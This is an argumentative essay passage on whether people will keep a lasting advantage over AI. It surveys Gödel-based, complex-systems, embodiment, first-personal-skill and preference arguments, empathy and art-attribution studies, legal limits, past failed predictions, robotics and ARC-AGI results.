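On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community certified it within a day with several independent checking programs.

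OpenAI's models had already solved other famous problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in September the models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October they proved the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns rotating a needle, in every number of dimensions. They also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm could solve a certain problem.

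These results show that machines can perform at the frontier of mathematics, but they do not refute Lucas's logical claim. He allowed that a machine might be better than a human mind in nearly every respect. Lean certifies only what follows from the axioms it is given, so if those axioms are consistent, it can never certify their Gödel sentence, however many famous conjectures AI proves. But Lucas's claim would not have helped a mathematician trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis before Claude did.

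A November 2026 editorial in The Indian Express, *Gödel and the logical limits of AI*, suggests that Gödel's theorems may still limit what AI can do. Such a limit would give people an advantage over machines only if people could go beyond it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) studies limits on AI in light of Gödel's results but explicitly does not aim to separate AI from human reasoning.

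Humans may also be ahead of machines in understanding mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that a certified answer does not really solve a problem, because mathematicians need a proof they can understand and use. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody yet fully understands that proof. That leaves mathematicians with work to do, but it doesn't show that they are better at it than machines. An AI system can also try to explain a proof, and readers can judge whether it succeeds. De Toffoli and Duede add that mathematicians invent concepts and connect distant fields, but they are describing what mathematics is for and give no reason why machines could not do these things too.

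### Conversation and society as complex systems

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that a computer can only run mathematical models, so giving it human-level intelligence would require an adequate mathematical model of human thought and behaviour. They think no such model is possible, because minds, languages and societies are complex systems whose parts affect one another in ways that depend on context and change over time.

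Conversation illustrates Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Whether a reply is good can depend on what the speakers want, what happened between them last year and a joke one of them made a minute ago. People also give words new meanings as they talk. Past conversations are therefore a poorer guide to future ones than past rolls of a die are to future rolls, because the die stays the same. Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can do well where the rules are stable, but deny that machines can master open-ended conversation or act in society as people do.

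The main weakness of this argument is that a machine can do a task without a full model of the person who usually does it. Chess programs beat grandmasters without simulating their brains. The developers of language models trained networks to predict text, and then to give replies that people rated highly, without writing down equations for the human mind. The result is a mathematical function, as Landgrebe and Smith say it must be, but it only has to produce one of many acceptable replies. A hotel receptionist can calm an angry guest without being able to predict the guest's next sentence.

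Unpredictability also limits people. Suppose errors in forecasting a system double every day. A person who can measure its present state to one part in a thousand has a useful forecast for about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. A machine that can measure it to one part in a million has one for about twenty days. Neither can usefully forecast day thirty, but the machine is the better forecaster.

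Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger point when they say that the social world keeps changing. A system trained on old conversations may cope badly with a new kind of dispute. But people also have to rely on what they learned in the past, so they keep an advantage only if they adapt better than machines. They may adapt better at present, since AI systems have been weak at learning continuously from experience. That weakness comes from how engineers have designed the systems so far, and the mathematics of complex systems does not make it permanent.

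One could test the claim by giving people and successive AI models long social tasks that arose after the models' training, such as settling a dispute over a new technology. If the models still did worse than people as their memory and training improved, Landgrebe and Smith would have some support. Their broader claim that machines could not hold open-ended conversations looked much weaker after OpenAI released ChatGPT, within months of the book's publication.

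### Living tissue and the body

Kevin Kelly argues on The Technium that very humanlike thought needs very humanlike wet tissue. He accepts that any computer can in principle carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. But real computers have limited amounts of both, and he argues that two very different kinds of hardware will not do the same thinking equally well in real time. He adds that the closer engineers came to copying human tissue, the more sense it would make to have a baby instead.

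Speed can matter. If a computer took an hour to simulate one second of brain activity, it might eventually write a good novel, but it could not catch a falling glass. Adding processors would help only if they could work on different parts of the simulation at once. But a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip performs billions of steps. Kelly gives no calculation to show that silicon must be slower.

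More importantly, Kelly's claim is about how closely a machine's thinking resembles a person's. Felten replied that a machine can outperform people without thinking like them, and Kelly himself says that thinking differently will be AI's main asset. His claim would show that humans keep a skill only if a machine needed humanlike thinking to perform it well enough, and he names no such skill.

In *The human biological advantage over AI*, published in *AI & Society* in 2025, Stewart (2024) argues that machines cannot appreciate the consequences of their actions or develop a dependable sense of right and wrong, because they cannot feel pain, fear and love throughout the body as people do through the central nervous system. He expects machines to become better than people at almost everything, and perhaps conscious, but thinks the central nervous system will give people a lasting advantage. He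 compares AI to a psychopath who imitates empathy to win someone's trust and then betrays them.

Stewart also argues that nobody could simulate what machines lack. He quotes an estimate that it would take about 2,000 years to analyse all the possible interactions among the proteins at one end of a single synapse, the junction between two neurons. He adds that repeating the evolution of human ethics might need a computer the size of the solar system and several hundred million years.

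These figures rest on the assumption that a machine must copy every molecule, or repeat the whole history of life, to behave as well as a person. An artificial heart pumps blood without copying the proteins in heart muscle. Children learn to treat others fairly in a few years, although human morality took far longer to develop. Stewart might answer that children are born with the results of evolution in their nervous systems, but psychopaths have nervous systems too, so having one does not guarantee a conscience. It is harder to tell whether feelings are necessary for dependable moral behaviour. The evidence would have to come from how machines and people behave over many years, especially when they could gain by cheating. If Stewart means only that people feel and machines do not, he may always be right, but that is not in itself a difference in skill.

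### The brain as proof of what is possible

The usual reply to claims of impossibility is that the brain is a physical system that, together with the body, performs every human skill. The laws of physics therefore allow a physical system to perform each of those skills, and a manufactured system with the right structure could do so too. Chalmers similarly argued in *The Singularity* that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. To end a human lead at a skill, a machine would only have to equal people, not surpass them.

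Someone who thinks the mind is not physical will reject the first step. Penrose accepts that physical processes in the brain produce conscious thought, but he believes no computer can simulate them. He thinks they probably involve quantum effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Even if he were right, engineers might still build a device that used the same physics.

Lucas similarly concedes that people might one day create a mind out of "valves and relays" that could answer Gödel questions. He says only that it would no longer count as a machine, because nobody could explain its behaviour from its parts. That distinction would hardly matter to an employer, and if an artificial mind can do the work, people have lost their lead.

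The argument from the brain shows that a machine with human-level abilities is possible in principle, but it doesn't show when anyone will build one or how much money, power and time it would need. A machine that matched the brain might need a power station, or take a week to do an hour's work, and then people would still do the job. People could also keep a lead at a skill that machines could have learned, if nobody ever found it worth the expense. And if the only way to reproduce the skill were to grow a human being, as Stewart believes, the result would be another person rather than a machine.

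### Skills that come from first-hand experience

*The Skill Content of AI*, by the economist Michael Wong (2026), presents a model in which some tasks stay human however cheap computing becomes. The model has two kinds of skill. *Distributional skill* comes from patterns in recorded data, such as legal texts or medical research. *First-personal skill* comes from living through situations, as when a doctor who has given many patients bad news senses that a patient's "I'm fine" is untrue. Wong assumes that AI has exactly zero first-personal skill, because training data record what such doctors said and did but not the experience behind it.

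Let *D* be the distributional skill that a worker or machine brings to a task, *H* the first-personal skill, and *α* the weight of first-personal skill in the task. Output is

((1 − *α*)*D*ʳ + *α H*ʳ)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

*σ* measures how easily one skill can replace the other. If *σ* is above 1, a lot of one skill can make up for having none of the other, as when a call-centre agent lacks warmth but solves the problem. If *σ* is below 1, each skill is useless without some of the other. According to Wong, this is the case when telling a patient they have cancer.

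The table shows the output of a person with 5 of each skill and of machines with much more distributional skill, when both skills have equal weight.

| | *D* | *H* | Output if the skills can replace each other (*σ* = 2) | Output if each needs the other (*σ* = ½) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Machine in Wong's model | 1,000 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Machine with a little first-personal skill | 1,000 | 1 | 266 | 2 |
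| Machine with more first-personal skill | 1,000 | 3 | 278 | 6 |

Cheaper computing raises *D* but never *H*, so a machine with an *H* of zero produces nothing in the last column even if *D* rises to a billion. The permanent human lead follows from that zero and the assumption that some tasks need both skills. *H* doesn't have to be exactly zero, since in this example a machine with unlimited distributional skill still does worse than the person as long as its *H* stays below 2.5. But a permanent lead requires an explanation of why *H* would stay below that level forever.

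Wong's evidence does not establish that machines cannot learn social skills. IKEA's chatbot, Billie, came to handle about 47 per cent of customer inquiries, while the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior designers. This shows which work IKEA thought people were better suited to at the time. Wong also scored 746 occupations on how much they involve caring for, persuading and working with others. These scores had little connection with most existing measures of exposure to AI once he allowed for how intellectually demanding each occupation was. The finding may only expose a gap in those measures. Wong's model also does not predict how much work stays human. His main simulation assumes that half of all tasks need both skills, though he says occupational data suggest between 15 and 35 per cent.

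The assumption that machines have none of what Wong calls first-personal skill is doubtful, because a machine doesn't need the doctor's inner experience to learn what the doctor notices. A camera can record a patient's posture, face and voice, and a follow-up interview can show whether the patient was really fine. With enough of both, a system could learn which signs matter. It could also learn from its own conversations with patients, which no existing collection of text contains. Stewart believes machines will never feel anything, but he still expects them to read the smallest signs of emotional pain. If he is right about that, machines will have at least some first-personal skill.

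Wong argues that such tasks are hard to measure because only someone taking part in the encounter can judge the result. But patients take part, so researchers can ask them whether they felt understood, and can check whether they remembered the diagnosis and came back for treatment. If no one could tell good work from bad, no one could justify the claim that people do it better than machines.

### Having an experience and doing a task

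Parents often test a baby's bath with an elbow, using the sensation of heat to decide whether the water is safe. A thermometer does the same job more accurately without feeling anything.

Chalmers distinguishes what it takes to simulate a person's physical actions from what it takes to produce conscious awareness, two questions that arguments about machine minds often confuse. A computer might be able to do everything a person does and still have no awareness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which sorts objections to the idea of conscious computers, places the Lucas–Penrose argument among those about inputs and outputs, because its conclusion is that a computer could not give all the answers a person can. An objection of that kind, if sound, would identify a skill that machines lack, whereas the objection that a machine would give the right answers but feel nothing would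 not.

Experience may still matter to performance despite this distinction. People may use feelings to notice things that no existing instrument detects, and it may be very hard to build an instrument that replaces those feelings. Researchers could test whether this is true of Wong's doctor by training systems on recordings of consultations and comparing them with experienced doctors, without telling the judges which was which. If the systems improved with more recordings, their first-personal skill would be able to rise above zero. Some patients would still prefer a doctor who had felt grief, even if a machine noticed everything the doctor noticed.

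## Work that people want or require a human to do

A patient who prefers a human doctor to an equally perceptive machine wants something other than skill. So do people who watch sprinting, since cars have been faster than sprinters for more than a century. Only humans can enter the Olympic 100 metres, and a court can't give a juror's seat to a program, however fair its verdicts. Someone whose father has just died may want to hear from an old friend even if a chatbot would put things better.

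Tasks that call for a human might seem to save the claim that people will always be better than machines at something. A task includes the conditions under which the customer wants it done. An Olympic footrace, for example, is a race between human runners, so no machine can ever win it. On this view, people have a permanent lead at every task that calls for a human.

The objection is that being human is a condition of entry to these tasks, not a skill. People can get better at skills such as running or weighing evidence, but they can't get better at being human. Restricting a task to humans also doesn't show that they do it better than machines, just as the fact that only a dog can win a dog show doesn't mean dogs do anything better than cats.

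The objection seems right for a question about skill. Skill can be separated from the wish for a human by hiding who did the work. If people still prefer the human's work, the human did something that the machine didn't. If their preference depends on knowing who made it, they want a human for some other reason. That reason may be a good one, since a widow can treasure her husband's ring above an exact copy. Grace and colleagues set such reasons aside in their survey of AI researchers. But a musician whose audience wants a human on stage has work whether or not a machine can play as well, so the wish for a human matters to the question of what people will be paid to do.

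### Susskind's two limits

Susskind thinks some tasks would remain for people even if machines could do all economically useful tasks more productively. He bases part of his case on the difference between an outcome and the process that leads to it. *Preference limits* arise where people would like a human to do the task, and *moral limits* where they believe a human ought to.

Some preferences for human work are aesthetic. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling and also marvel that a person painted it. Susskind sees the same taste in the market for hand-brewed coffee and hand-tailored suits. Other preferences concern achievement. People enjoy watching someone outdo other human beings, and Susskind expects them to be much less interested in a race between two companies' robots.

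The remaining preferences concern empathy, which Susskind divides into two parts. *Cognitive empathy* is understanding what another person feels, and machines already do this well, in many cases better than people. *Affective empathy* is feeling it too. Susskind sees no progress there and expects none unless somebody builds a machine that is in some sense conscious. But he warns professionals not to rely too heavily on this advantage. People used to pay a friendly cashier and sit down with an accountant, and many now use a self-checkout and tax software because they wanted their groceries and a finished tax return. Empathy limits automation only where people want the human contact itself, as someone who is dying may.

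The moral limits apply to decisions such as sentencing a criminal or firing a weapon. Some philosophers follow Kant and hold that only rational beings like us can exercise moral judgment, which a machine could copy but not have. Others say that only a person can be responsible for the result. Susskind takes a third reason, solidarity, from the philosopher John Tasioulas. When one human judges another, both share a rational nature, and a defendant might reasonably care about that.

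Susskind doubts that all of this will last. Preferences would be a permanent barrier only if they were *lexicographic*, ordered like words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. A patient with such preferences would choose a human doctor who was right half the time over a machine that was never wrong. Most patients are surely more flexible. One of them might value having a human doctor as much as three extra percentage points of accuracy. If the doctor is right 90 per cent of the time, this patient would turn down a machine that is right 92 per cent of the time but accept one that is right 95 per cent. Tastes can also reverse. Susskind imagines listeners who come to prefer music by AI because it draws on the whole of human experience rather than one composer's.

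Moral limits on the use of machines are easier to defend if they don't depend on results. Someone who wants human judges because people can explain their decisions is making a claim about outcomes, and machines may come to give better explanations than people, since even doctors, when pressed, often fall back on instinct. Improvements in machines can't refute the view that a human must judge whatever the results. But if human judges convicted one innocent defendant in a hundred and machines one in ten thousand, holding that view would mean accepting many wrongful convictions that machines would avoid. Susskind expects the view to become harder to hold as machines improve.

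### Chess without the best player

Chess between people has survived even though programs now play far better than people do. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov wondered whether professional tournaments would continue and whether people would play at all. He put his hopes in "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. That didn't last, because programs became so strong that it is no longer clear the person adds anything. But people kept playing each other, and at the end of 2022 the New York Times reported that chess was more popular than at any time since the 1972 match between Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky.

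Human chess remains popular even though anyone can watch two programs play better chess for free. But chess is about as favourable a case as one could find, because nobody needs the moves for anything. Spectators may enjoy a game more when a grandmaster blunders, whereas a surgeon's blunder can kill someone. The popularity of chess is good evidence that people will go on watching and playing against other people, but weak evidence about any work whose result matters to the customer.

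### The same words under two labels

People tend to rate emotional support as more empathic when they believe a human wrote it. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest set of experiments on this, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read a reply. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written it. Those participants rated the replies as more empathic, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread). Across the nine studies, the gap came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a "human" reply also rated it lower.

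Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a newer model and 272 people. The average rating was 9.2 out of 10 under the human label and 8.5 under the AI label, a slightly larger effect than in the original. The difference was clear for affective empathy and the wish to help but not statistically significant for cognitive empathy, which roughly fits Susskind's distinction.

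AI wrote all the replies in these studies, so they measure the value of the label but can't show whether people or AI write better replies. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, varied both the author and the label. They took 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, an old OpenAI model, and assigned labels regardless of the true author. These are the average scores out of five for overall quality in the first experiment, which had 641 participants.

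| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a person | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Written by AI | 4.13 | 3.91 |

The AI advice did better under either label, and the label had no statistically significant effect. In a second experiment, with 500 people and a more prominent label, advice scored higher when it was marked as human (3.91) than when it was marked as AI (3.60). The true author mattered more, with advice written by AI scoring 4.05 and advice written by people scoring 3.46.

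The results for emotional empathy were different. In the second experiment, readers saw more of it in advice labelled as human (3.41 against 3.08), but who had actually written the advice made no difference. Readers apparently couldn't find the shared feeling in the words and inferred it from the label. If so, at least in writing, people want emotional empathy from a human even though humans aren't visibly better at it.

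The human advice came from ordinary participants, so it was probably fairly easy to beat. But Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared AI with trained crisis responders, and evaluators still rated AI as more compassionate. They also describe an earlier experiment in which correctly labelled replies from people and from AI made recipients feel equally heard, possibly because the AI's better writing offset the effect of its label. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites an average advantage for AI text of 0.54 standard deviations across 19 comparisons. The label effects that Rubin and Zhao measured, 0.34 and 0.47, are of similar size, though one can't simply subtract figures from different studies.

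People's ratings of replies don't always match their choice of who should write them. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants pick between a human and an AI, told them the truth about the source and gave them what they had picked. In four studies, people chose the human between 57 and 62 per cent of the time, but rated the AI replies as more empathic. The pattern held when participants described situations from their own lives. A majority of about 58 per cent is a real preference, but it is too small to keep machines out of this work, and about a quarter of the people in that study chose AI most of the time. However, participants in Rubin's research were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot would have answered at once, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy,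 Even When AI Says the Same Thing*.

All of these studies used strangers. A friend of twenty years offers a shared history and the knowledge that she chose to spend her evening helping, and I know of no label that conveys either. As Wenger and colleagues point out, people may also become attached to a chatbot they talk to every day, so repeated contact could strengthen or weaken the preference for a human.

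### Art, and what buyers pay for it

Readers also judge literary writing differently depending on whether they think a person or a machine wrote it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed 556 readers passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story in many styles. They paired these with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles and asked which fitted the style better. Readers who didn't know who had written each passage chose the AI version 55.3 per cent of the time. With correct labels the figure fell to 47.8 per cent, and with the labels swapped it rose to 61.5 per cent. Correct labels therefore removed GPT-4's small lead but didn't give Queneau a clear one.

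People's stated views of a work may not predict what they will pay for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 participants the start of a short story and asked how much money or work they would give to read the rest. Those who believed AI had written the story thought less of it, but they offered as much and read for as long as the others. Afterwards, almost 40 per cent said they would have paid less for a story by AI.

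People also can't reliably tell AI pictures from human ones. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human or AI work. The median score was 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent of the favourites were by AI. In every group, whether friendly or hostile to AI art, at least a third of respondents had an AI favourite that they took for human work. The study can't establish whether people liked pictures because they thought a human had made them or the other way round.

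Sales figures, such as those from the music service Deezer, look like better evidence of a lasting taste for human work. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, yet they account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, typically to collect royalties for plays that no listener had requested.

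Most of that gap probably has little to do with taste. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners rarely come across them. Many uploaders wanted royalties, not fans. The first percentage is also a share of new uploads, while the second is a share of streams across the whole catalogue, where new songs compete with all the older ones. A fair test would be to recommend new AI tracks and new tracks by unknown musicians equally often and count how many listeners came back.

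Deezer (2025) commissioned a survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, in which 97 per cent failed to tell AI music from human music after hearing two AI songs and one real one. If passing meant getting all three right, random guessing would have produced a 12.5 per cent pass rate, so people may have been inclined to hear AI songs as human. Even so, 45 per cent of streaming users wanted to filter out AI music, and Deezer plans to let them do so before the end of 2026. However, Simpson's *Daily deliveries keep increasing* mentions an AI song that reportedly reached number one on the American iTunes sales chart in April 2026, though few people now buy music there.

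CGTrader, a marketplace for the 3D models that architects and game designers use, shows a similar gap. Fortune (2026) reports that AI-made models were about 17 per cent of uploads but only 2.6 per cent of sales and about 1.1 per cent of revenue. On average, an AI model that sold therefore earned less than half as much as the average sale. Professional buyers may simply have found the AI models harder to use, in which case better AI would close the gap.

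### How much better or cheaper a machine would have to be

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about automating a sample of 940 occupations, as described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants considered the occupations first with AI as it was, and then with AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. Support for automation rose from 30 per cent of occupations to 58 per cent.

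The resistance persisted for 12 per cent of occupations. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists average scores for moral repugnance on a scale from 1 to 7: 5.91 for replacing clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists and 5.52 for athletes, against 2.17 for file clerks. With about 25 ratings per occupation, the exact order is unreliable, but the gap between clergy and file clerks is too wide to be due to chance. In a survey described in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), most American opponents of AI also said they wouldn't change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial.

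Objecting to a machine in a poll is easier than refusing to use one when help is expensive and a chatbot is free. Therapists are near the top of the repugnance list, yet Festor and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support. Some of them would no doubt have preferred a person. The 12 per cent is probably best read as the work where people would object most to a machine, rather than as a forecast of where they will refuse to use one.

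A preference for human work is also worth little to the worker if customers can't tell who did it. Suppose a reader would pay £20 for a novel by a person and £4 for one by a machine. If half the novels sold as human work are secretly by AI, a book with a human label is worth about £12 to her. Novelists who need £15 a copy then give up, which raises the share of fakes and lowers the value of the label further. Columbia Business School reports experiments suggesting that artists may be able to protect their prices by clearly distinguishing their work from AI's, but only if buyers believe them. Live performers, sports coaches and priests have less of this problem because customers can see them, at least until robots become very convincing.

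### When the law requires a person

The law sometimes requires a human to do a job. Jurors in American federal courts, for example, must be citizens. A court can check that a juror is human, and a defendant can't choose a cheaper machine instead. The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect them. Rules like these can keep a job human long after most individual customers would have switched to machines.

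Laws can't permanently reserve a job for people, because legislators can change them, and a legislature that reserved the job because people did it better will lose that reason once machines overtake them. Reserving it because someone must be answerable is easier to defend, but being answerable may require very little of the person. An official who has to approve 240 machine recommendations in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. She can be held responsible for all of them, but if she almost never disagrees, the recommendations are deciding the cases. That would satisfy people who want somebody to blame, but not those who think moral judgment belongs to humans, or a defendant who wanted another person to have thought about the case.

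## Skills once thought safe from machines, and where people still lead

A law or a customer's preference can keep a job human even after machines have become more skilled at it. Since the first computers, people have tried to predict whether machines would surpass human skill, and many named an ability they thought machines would never acquire, or not for a very long time.

### Predictions from 1950 to 2013

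Alan Turing listed early examples in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper in which he proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. People had said that no machine would ever be kind, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, make mistakes, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience, use words properly or do something really new. Turing suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and could each do only one narrow job.

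Some claims about what machines can't do have plainly proved false. By the end of the 1950s, a draughts program was improving with practice, and language models now use words properly by any ordinary standard. The AI proofs of 2026 are new, at least in mathematics. But the claim that no machine can enjoy strawberries isn't about skill, and nobody can test it without first agreeing on what would count as enjoyment.

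Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play his game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. No program came close in 2000. In 2025, about 25 years later than Turing expected, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that a program had met his standard. Judges in their experiment talked to a person and a program for five minutes. When the program was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, they chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time.

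The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such optimism in a 1965 report and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that a chess master sees at once which part of the board matters, without working through thousands of continuations. Programs that followed rules had no such intuition, and the number of continuations grows too fast to check them all. But a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus in 1967, and calculation was enough for Deep Blue to beat the world champion in 1997, when it examined about 200 million positions a second. Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat one of the strongest programs in a hundred-game match without losing a game. It used a neural network to select which moves to examine, and searched roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as its opponent. Dreyfus seems to have been right that strong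 play can rest on something like intuition, but machines were able to acquire it.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would beat everyone at it. He thought a program that could beat everyone would need general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Deep Blue could only play chess. Hofstadter also thought that a program would need to have feelings and make its own way through the world before it could write beautiful music. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach and two imitations, one by a music professor and one by a program that the composer David Cope had written. The listeners took the program's piece for the real Bach. That refutes Hofstadter's claim if "beautiful" means good enough for an audience to mistake it for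 Bach, but he may have meant something that no such test could measure.

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2003) drew a more practical line between routine tasks, for which a programmer can write explicit rules, and non-routine tasks, which people do without being able to state the rules. They counted record-keeping and repetitive assembly as routine, and truck driving, cleaning, medical diagnosis and legal writing as non-routine. The distinction helped explain how American jobs had changed since 1960, but it was already a poor guide to what machines could learn. One of their non-routine examples was reading the handwriting on a cheque, but in 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues had already described a neural network that was reading several million cheques a day.

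Levy and Murnane applied the distinction to driving in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They wrote that a left turn against oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules a driver follows. This looked sensible in March 2004, when the American military held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert and the best one travelled less than eight. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and Waymo's cars now turn left across city traffic with paying passengers. Engineers relied heavily on programs that learn from examples instead of writing down everything a driver knows.

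In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They expected the rest to be protected by the need for creativity, social intelligence, and dexterity, especially in cramped or untidy places. Dexterity has held up best. Creativity has failed as a barrier in mathematics, where a computer can check the result, but less clearly in prose. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* still called AI remarkably bad at writing. Social intelligence has also partly failed as a barrier. Readers in studies rate AI's written advice above people's, but those studies did not test negotiating in person or persuading a frightened child to take medicine.

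| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Turing's critics, 1950: no machine will learn from experience or use words properly | Failed |
| Turing's critics, 1950: no machine will fall in love or enjoy strawberries | Too vague to test, and not about skill |
| Dreyfus, 1965 and 1972: rule-following programs cannot replace a master's intuition | Failed for results at chess, partly right about how to play well |
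| Hofstadter, 1979: no program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Failed in 1997 |
| Hofstadter, 1979: beautiful music requires a program that has lived and felt | Failed if passing for Bach is enough, otherwise too vague |
| Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003: computers replace people at tasks with explicit rules | Failed for driving and much written work, still a fair guide for cleaning |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004: nobody will find the rules for a left turn in traffic | Failed as a forecast about driving |
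| Frey and Osborne, 2013: dexterity, creativity and social intelligence protect jobs | Holds for dexterity, partly for the other two |

Several of these forecasters correctly noticed that nobody could write down the rules for a skill, but wrongly assumed that a machine would need written rules. That assumption reflected the programming methods of the time. Explanations of a present human lead that rely on what today's models cannot do will probably hold only until the design of those models changes.

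### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a prediction that has held up better. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that engineers could fairly easily make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but had great difficulty giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The idea that what people find hard is often easy to automate, and vice versa, is now called *Moravec's paradox*. Moravec's explanation was that sight and movement evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are probably not very good at it.

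A shortage of training data may be a simpler explanation for part of the human lead at physical work. Developers could train language models on an enormous quantity of text that people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how hard fingers press on an egg. If this shortage is the main obstacle, companies can reduce it by running more robots, and the human lead will shrink as they do.

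Moravec's paradox also has exceptions. Telling which of two lamps is brighter is easy for both people and machines, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both. People rarely mention such cases because they are not paradoxical. Recognising faces was once a standard example of a skill that came naturally to people but not to computers, and machines now do it very well. Moravec was right about the order in which machines acquired many skills, but that gives no reason to think they will never acquire the remaining ones.

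### Robots in the home and in the factory

Housework remains one of the clearest human leads. Robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of human and machine performance. The review assumes a human score of 100 per cent because people do such tasks routinely, but nobody measured it. People sometimes fail at these tasks, so a measured score would be a little lower, though still far above the robots' score.

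Robots do much better where the surroundings stay the same. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A factory can present similar parts in similar places all day, while kitchens vary in layout and often have objects in the way.

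General models are also getting better at controlling robots, at least in simulation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent in November 2026 on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6 per cent. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for some of the robot tasks it could do. The test involves no real objects that can slip or break, so it is weaker evidence about kitchens than the 12 per cent figure. But the score more than doubled between versions, and the household figure may already be too low.

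### Learning the rules of a new game

Until September 2026, people had a large and well-measured lead at working out unfamiliar rules. The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this ability without rewarding stored knowledge. Each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The player must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62 per cent of 13,405 recorded attempts, in a median time of 2.2 minutes. Leading AI systems scored under 5 per cent when the test appeared in March 2025, and the best entry in that year's competition reached 24 per cent (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 the organisers announced that the new winner had scored 91.25 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

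The ARC Prize Foundation had meanwhile made a harder version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which uses game-like environments with no instructions. The player has to try actions, see what changes, guess the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 environments and a study of 458 members of the public. Scores depend on how many actions the player uses compared with people, so blind trial and error scores poorly.

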